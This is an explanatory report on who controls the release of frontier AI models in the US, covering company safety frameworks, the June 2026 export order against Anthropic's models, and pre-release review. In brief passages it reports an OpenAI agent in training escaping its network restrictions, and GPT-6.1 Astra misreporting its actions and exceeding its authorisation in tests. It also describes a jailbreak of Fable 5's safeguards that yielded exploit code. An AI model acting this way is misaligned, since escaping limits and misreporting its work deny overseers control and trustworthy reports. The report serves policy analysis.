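# Executive versus Legislative Control of Frontier AI Deployment Decisions

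## Who decides now whether a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Laws usually define these models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the developer's revenue or test results. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. As of 4 December 2026, these companies still make most decisions about who may use their models. No US federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

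The executive is the president or government, along with the ministries and agencies that carry out the law, while the legislature is the elected body that makes law, approves spending and oversees the executive. In the United States, the executive has moved first. In 2026 it issued an order concerning Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was already released, and Executive Order 14409 deals with government review of models before release. Otherwise it has relied on the companies' consent. In September, six technology chiefs signed an accord with President Trump whose measures, such as internal and external safety audits, are largely voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Several bills and drafts are circulating in Congress, but as of 4 December there was no clear consensus on what a final law should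 contain.

### The decisions at issue

People speak of "releasing" a model as if it were one act. Developers in fact face at least six decisions, often months apart:

- Training the model, or continuing to train it.
- Using it inside the company. Engineers may work with a model for weeks before any customer sees it, often on the firm's own code and servers.
- Giving it to selected partners, under contract terms that can limit what they do with it.
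- Releasing it generally, through a chat product or through an interface that other companies' software can call.
- Publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, or alter it.
- Withdrawing it. This works for as long as the model runs only on computers that the developer or its contractors control. Nobody can recall published weights.

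A different party can decide each of these. A firm's managers can stop a training run without asking anyone outside the firm. A partner with early access chooses how to use the model within the terms of its contract. Once the weights are public, everyone who downloads them decides whether and how to deploy the model. A government could order a withdrawal even if it had no part in the decision to release.

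A decision at one stage also doesn't settle the others. On 20 September 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent in training (a model that acts on its own using software tools) got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. That decision concerned training and internal use, and the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI called off the same month.

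A single model can also be at two stages of release at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted.

A regulatory hook is a point at which the law lets a public body impose a duty on a developer or veto its decision. A law whose only hook is general release doesn't cover anything the developer does with a model before then. Anthropic, for example, never released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but its staff used the model for six weeks before it was announced.

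### From test results to a signature

Inside the firm, the process starts with capability tests. For Mythos Preview, some of these were automated. In others, known as "red teaming," outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials measured how much better people performed a dangerous task with the model than without it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, specialists write up the findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the firm's safety policy, then determines how the findings affect the company's latest overall risk assessment.

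A firm judges its models against its own safety framework, which names the dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for serious sabotage by the AI itself, and the automation of research in sensitive fields. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

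Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors, learn of the decision promptly after the two executives have made it. Their explicit approval is necessary only when a major role in the case for going ahead is played by a "marginal risk" argument, which is the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

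OpenAI's procedure has similar parts. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff prepare one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews both and judges the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's announcement of the current version, the group then recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that the committee has the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Formally, then, OpenAI's directors have more power at the moment of launch than Anthropic's do.

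The framework sets two thresholds in each field. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also specifies that standard, so it decides when the halt ends. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it has released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

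Nobody outside the company has a vote in either procedure. Government organisations were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it took their results into account, though it was not required to.

### Two models held back

The release of Mythos Preview followed this sequence. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, its first of the kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing,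 it gave access to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

The restriction came from the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, not from the company's safety framework. In a footnote, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The assessment under that policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and cyberattack is not among the four capabilities for which the policy sets thresholds. The leaders could therefore have decided otherwise without breaking any of their own rules.

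OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. However, it gave up less often when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between such qualities and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. She added that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which leaves open how high it is for models kept inside the company.

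These decisions have real effects. OpenAI gave up a flagship launch just before its developer conference. But the public account of what the tests found comes from OpenAI, largely through Jain's remarks to the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI sets the standard and can change it.

### Rewriting the rules

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this general pledge. It took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally.

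Two narrower promises to delay replaced it. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic for now defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

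Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post on the new version. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, since tests could neither rule out a danger nor establish it. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. These reasons rest on a collective action argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development. In a blunter statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company said it would "no longer abide by" the commitment and cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

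The collective-action argument is serious, but if it is right, it applies to every developer's voluntary pledges. A pledge that lapses when rivals catch up cannot replace a rule that binds them all. Anthropic more or less accepts this. It says in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation.

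Anthropic's (2026) version history lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust the power to ask for outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom, and the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

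OpenAI loosened its own rules in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's earlier framework ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, while the new version left open the possibility of releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The developer also enforces its own policy. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to publish an analysis of the model's risks when its policy required one. Whether or not this is true, the policy gives no outside body the power to order a remedy. Staff can report breaches internally, the board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. Some lawmakers have begun to turn such policies into legal duties, and OpenAI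 (2026) now publishes a separate framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and EU requirements.

### What a legislature can do

A legislature has four main powers that bear on the release of AI models. The first is to make law, and any binding order to a private company must ultimately rest on some law. That law is often old. Legislatures delegate rule-making or decision power to executive bodies, which may use it decades later on a technology that nobody had in mind when the law passed.

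A legislature also controls funding, which an agency that tests models needs for staff and computers. It may vote on appointments, as the US Senate does on cabinet members, and senators can ask a nominee for promises before voting to confirm. Its committees can investigate by calling witnesses, demanding documents and publishing what they find. A hearing cannot stop a release, though it can make one embarrassing. Funding and confirmation votes affect AI companies only indirectly, through the executive.

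How far these powers go depends on how the executive is chosen and removed. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government sits in parliament and can be dismissed by a majority there. But that majority is the government's own party or coalition, so the government usually decides which bills pass. In the United States, voters elect the president separately from Congress. Congress can remove him only by impeaching and convicting him for grave misconduct, not for bad policy, so the two can disagree for years.

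The president can sign or veto a bill that has passed both chambers. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate if every seat is filled and every member votes.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. As of 1 December, they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few races still open, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republicans keep their present majorities until the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats would then need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. They would usually need four Republican senators just to pass a bill, because most Senate bills take 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic (The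 Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026).

Trump said before the election that he would "become Mr. Veto" and that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). He cannot veto a subpoena, a hearing or a Senate vote against a nominee. The 12 annual spending bills need his signature, but he also needs them passed, because much of the government runs out of money without them. From January, Democrats can therefore investigate AI companies, and the agencies that deal with them, without Republican votes. A statute on frontier models would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. Associated Press notes that some Republicans have already joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development.

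## Can the executive pull a released model without a new law?

The executive did this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control statute to take Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from every customer in the world for 18 days. It acted without a vote in Congress or a judge's approval. It is unclear whether the statute gives the department this power. Several of the lawyers who have analysed the order doubt that it does, and no court has ruled on the question.

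### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has the stronger safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards. Its researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

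On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commentators had to guess at its legal basis for the first few days, until Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

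A "foreign person" in these rules is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The definition covers Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The June order amounted to a recall inside the United States only because the developer had not verified who its users were. A developer that had already done so could have cut off foreigners and kept its American customers. Even on the government's own reading, then, export law lets it bar foreigners from using a model but gives it no general power to recall one.

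Negotiations began at once. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. A third letter on 30 June withdrew the requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

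To redeploy the model, Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for its research. No statute required the classifier or these commitments, some of which built on existing cooperation.

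### Two accounts of one flaw

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the administration's case as told by David Sacks, its former AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, but Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

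Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could reproduce the one exploit.

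If that is right, the order denied Chinese military intelligence nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model, at least for this technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

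The government's worry had some basis. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Someone who gets through those safeguards in one place might get through in another. But by the time the order ended, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this flaw, though the administration could change that by publishing its own evaluation.

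The choice of target also raised suspicion. The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

### Customers and governments abroad

Foreign users lost the models without notice, even though the government had found no fault with their conduct. Some were organisations that used Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in their own software. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

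Rivals used the ban to promote alternatives. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended that customers around the world use open-weight models so that nobody could switch them off. Lawfare, which reported both, expects the loss of trust to outlast the ban. That loss matters commercially because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out. It also makes such bans less effective, because a letter to an American company affects fewer foreign customers as more of them switch to models that run on their own machines.

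The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June shutdown suggests otherwise for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic cut off access worldwide by midnight, though it could not distinguish between users.

### The legal theory

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning commodities, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled items for exporters to check.

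An is-informed letter is quicker. In it, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The company must comply as soon as it is notified, and BIS does not have to make the letter or its reasons public.

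*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 Act and allows "interim controls" on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with a foreign military-intelligence service.

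The order also depends on the idea of a "deemed export" to reach foreigners inside the United States. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American company shows a controlled blueprint to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, that counts as an export to Canada.

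Each of these provisions fits the case poorly in some respect. The military-intelligence rule concerns named countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to the entire world. A possible defence is that if Anthropic can't tell which foreign users are Russian officers, any foreign account could be a route to Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the public record gives the finding of a risk a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But it knows of no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's published text of the rule also refers to requiring a licence for "specific exports", which would be a strange way to describe all exports to everyone.

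### Is using a model an export?

The government's theory is weakest on whether Anthropic exports anything when someone uses Fable 5 through a chat window or an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but the model stays on those servers.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control.

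The model's weights fit most clearly because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company would need in order to fix the safeguards.

Some of a model's outputs might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary for the development, production or use of other items. Instructions for building a cyberweapon, for example, might well qualify. An article in Just Security had already argued that foreign adversaries can extract controlled technical information from a model without obtaining its weights. However, Lutnick's order covered the models themselves rather than particular outputs, and according to Mayer Brown, it did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

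That leaves access to the running model, which Anthropic had to shut off. The department's past position counts against it here. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using cloud software remotely is not an export, so long as the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 BIS rule, which explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" because it does not reveal the technology.

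The government's best reply is that access to a model may gradually leak the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. With effort, a skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If handing over object code isn't a release even though source code can be slowly and imperfectly recovered from it, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session a release.

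The analogy isn't perfect. Distillation may be cheaper and more useful than reverse engineering, and the government mostly fears that someone will use Fable 5 rather than copy it. On balance, the second point weakens the government's case, because a fear of use is a reason to regulate a service, and BIS has long treated cloud services as outside the regulations.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the regulations. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department does not yet have this authority. Courts tend to be cautious about such inferences because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. Still, the House vote makes it awkward for the department to claim that it already has the power.

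Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 fell under the regulations' exemption for software that has already been published. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible, given how widely the model had spread. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the software at all. A lawyer can plead both in the alternative, though the claim that there was no release seems much stronger.

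### Did the department need a published rule?

Section 4817(a) requires the president to run a regular interagency process, including a public comment period, to identify emerging and foundational technologies. Section 4817(b) requires the Commerce Secretary to control the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may do so provisionally, for example by "informing a person that a license is required", according to the text reproduced by FindLaw.

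So Congress explicitly approved is-informed letters, but the dispute is about what must happen before BIS sends one. On a literal reading, a technology must first go through the identification process, and the letter is a temporary control until BIS writes full regulations. The government could answer that an interim control is of little use in an emergency if it has to wait for public comment. That is a fair policy argument, but a court would have to ignore the word "identified" to accept it.

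BIS did have the more regular option of publishing a control. Mayer Brown suggests that it could do so in a holding category of its list, known as 0Y521, once it has worked out which technical features of a model concern it. Every developer would then know which models were controlled. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had similarly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". As a result, no published rule covered Fable 5 when Anthropic released it.

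### What a court could do

People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. But section 4821 of title 50 (official text at GovInfo) exempts export control functions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions.

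Earlier Congresses are partly to blame when the executive acts without explanation, as legislators now complain, because they chose this exemption more than once. The Export Administration Act of 1979 already had such an exemption, the only one among the major export-control statutes according to a volume from the National Academies Press. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, called the exemption unnecessary and recommended repeal. Congress still included it in the new law in 2018.

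The exemption makes duties in the 2018 Act itself, such as the comment period in section 4817, hard to enforce, but it does not cancel them. A company could still bring constitutional claims, for instance that the government took away its business without due process. It could also argue that the department acted wholly outside its statutory powers, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court described this kind of claim, called ultra vires review, as very narrow and available only when an agency does something that a statute specifically forbids.

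*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) is more helpful to challengers. In that case, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means and to stop deferring to an agency's reading of it. That could decide a dispute over the meaning of "export." But the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which export controls are exempt, so it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to them.

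Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order as beyond the department's powers. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The question is still open. It could easily stay open next time too, because an order that lasts two or three weeks can achieve its purpose before a judge considers it.

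### Emergency powers

The other statute lawyers discuss is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Most US sanctions are based on it. In one respect it suits the case better than export law does. The Treasury already uses it to stop American firms from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia, so the government would not have to argue that a chat with a model counts as an export.

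The Harvard essay nonetheless calls the IEEPA route "even shakier". The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Legion made this argument in its complaint. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency declaration on communications technology would not help much either, because it covers imports from foreign adversaries, while the June order covered exports to everyone.

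In February 2026, four months before the order, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling shows that the justices will not read a vague phrase in an emergency law as a grant of vast economic power. But it is less of an obstacle to banning foreign use of a model, because IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest, while it never mentions tariffs. A ban on foreign use is much closer to that express power. The Berman Amendment is probably a bigger obstacle to such a ban.

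### What Congress asked, and what it learned

On 18 June, while both models were still off, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could return and on what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the process that section 4817 requires, although they cited the wrong paragraph for it. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary.

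Four members' signatures cannot compel an answer. On 26 June Lutnick did send a letter, the one to Anthropic that partly restored Mythos 5.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, answered some questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing (S&P Global, 2026). Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that this function sits elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI, which, according to Anthropic, thought highly of the safeguards. Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts can both be true, since safeguards can be very strong and still leave a risk that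 officials won't accept, but Congress can't tell whether they are without the evaluation.

Kessler also said that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments have a say in BIS's decisions on licence applications, but he explained that BIS doesn't necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters. His answer was about licences, while the question in the House letter was about the separate process for identifying an emerging technology. S&P Global's report includes no answer from Kessler to that question and no criteria for imposing or lifting such an order.

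Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. The law gives Congress little protection against this. Before changing the Export Administration Regulations, the president must notify one committee in each chamber and explain the reasons for the change, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*. A letter to Anthropic does not change the published regulations, so the department can argue that no notice is required.

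Congress did have something Kessler wanted, since BIS was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, and Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Another Republican, Bill Huizenga, asked why BIS had not acted on a letter that four committee chairmen had sent in October 2025 about other high-risk technologies. Chairmen of the president's own party had waited nine months for action, so the June letter was unlikely to get a better response.

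Legislators may still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Lieu, who signed the June letter, has also co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, and Rozenshtein calls on Congress to write one with real standards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants remedies between those two extremes. A statute could provide them, for example by letting an agency order a fix within days and withdraw the model only if the developer fails to deliver it.

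For now, the June order can still serve as a precedent. Review under the president's June executive order is voluntary, so at the hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler did not claim such a power, but said developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they don't follow the executive order.

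## How voluntary is the US government's pre-release review?

The review is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A developer can decline to show the government anything without penalty. But later that month OpenAI held back a general launch at the government's request, two weeks after a Commerce Department order had taken Anthropic's newest models offline. A large developer with customers abroad now has strong reasons to do what officials ask, although no law requires it.

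### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is an order mostly about defending computer systems against attack, but Section 3 deals with new models. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA determines the threshold after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns about its result.

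Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government sees the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. The order sets no waiting period between release to partners and release to the public, and it gives officials no decision to make at that step.

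The choice of partners still gives officials influence. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a bank or a security company, and the order contains no criteria for choosing among them and no way for those left out to appeal.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed. Trump gave up little by including the clause, because a president needs a statute to impose a licence on private companies anyway. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* therefore goes too far when it says the clause rules out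 an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that submits a model and hears nothing has no legal claim to an answer.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Tom's Hardware reported that the May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. The draft also reportedly included a framework to "vet the national security risks" of frontier models. The signed order contains no such language, according to Binary Breakaway's blog post *Trump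 Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*.

The industry may have had good arguments, since ninety days is a long time when rivals release new models every few months. But legislators would normally debate the length of a safety review in committee, with amendments and recorded votes. Here the president settled it within 12 days, and the public record consists of a few press reports about phone calls.

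### A framework that the White House won't publish

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

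*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, published by the Croatian news site tportal, summarises further details reported by Axios. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. Only developers and researchers who needed the criteria for covered models and the testing methods would receive them. An official also said that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

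The framework's text was still confidential on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even admit that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

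It had not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its own safety institute works with the same companies.

It isn't publicly known whether any member of Congress has read the framework. By August, when Conner set out his case, several senators had written to the administration asking for information about it, so they presumably had not read it by then. Three of the companies under review had commented on the draft before senators could find out what was in it.

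### The agreements with CAISI

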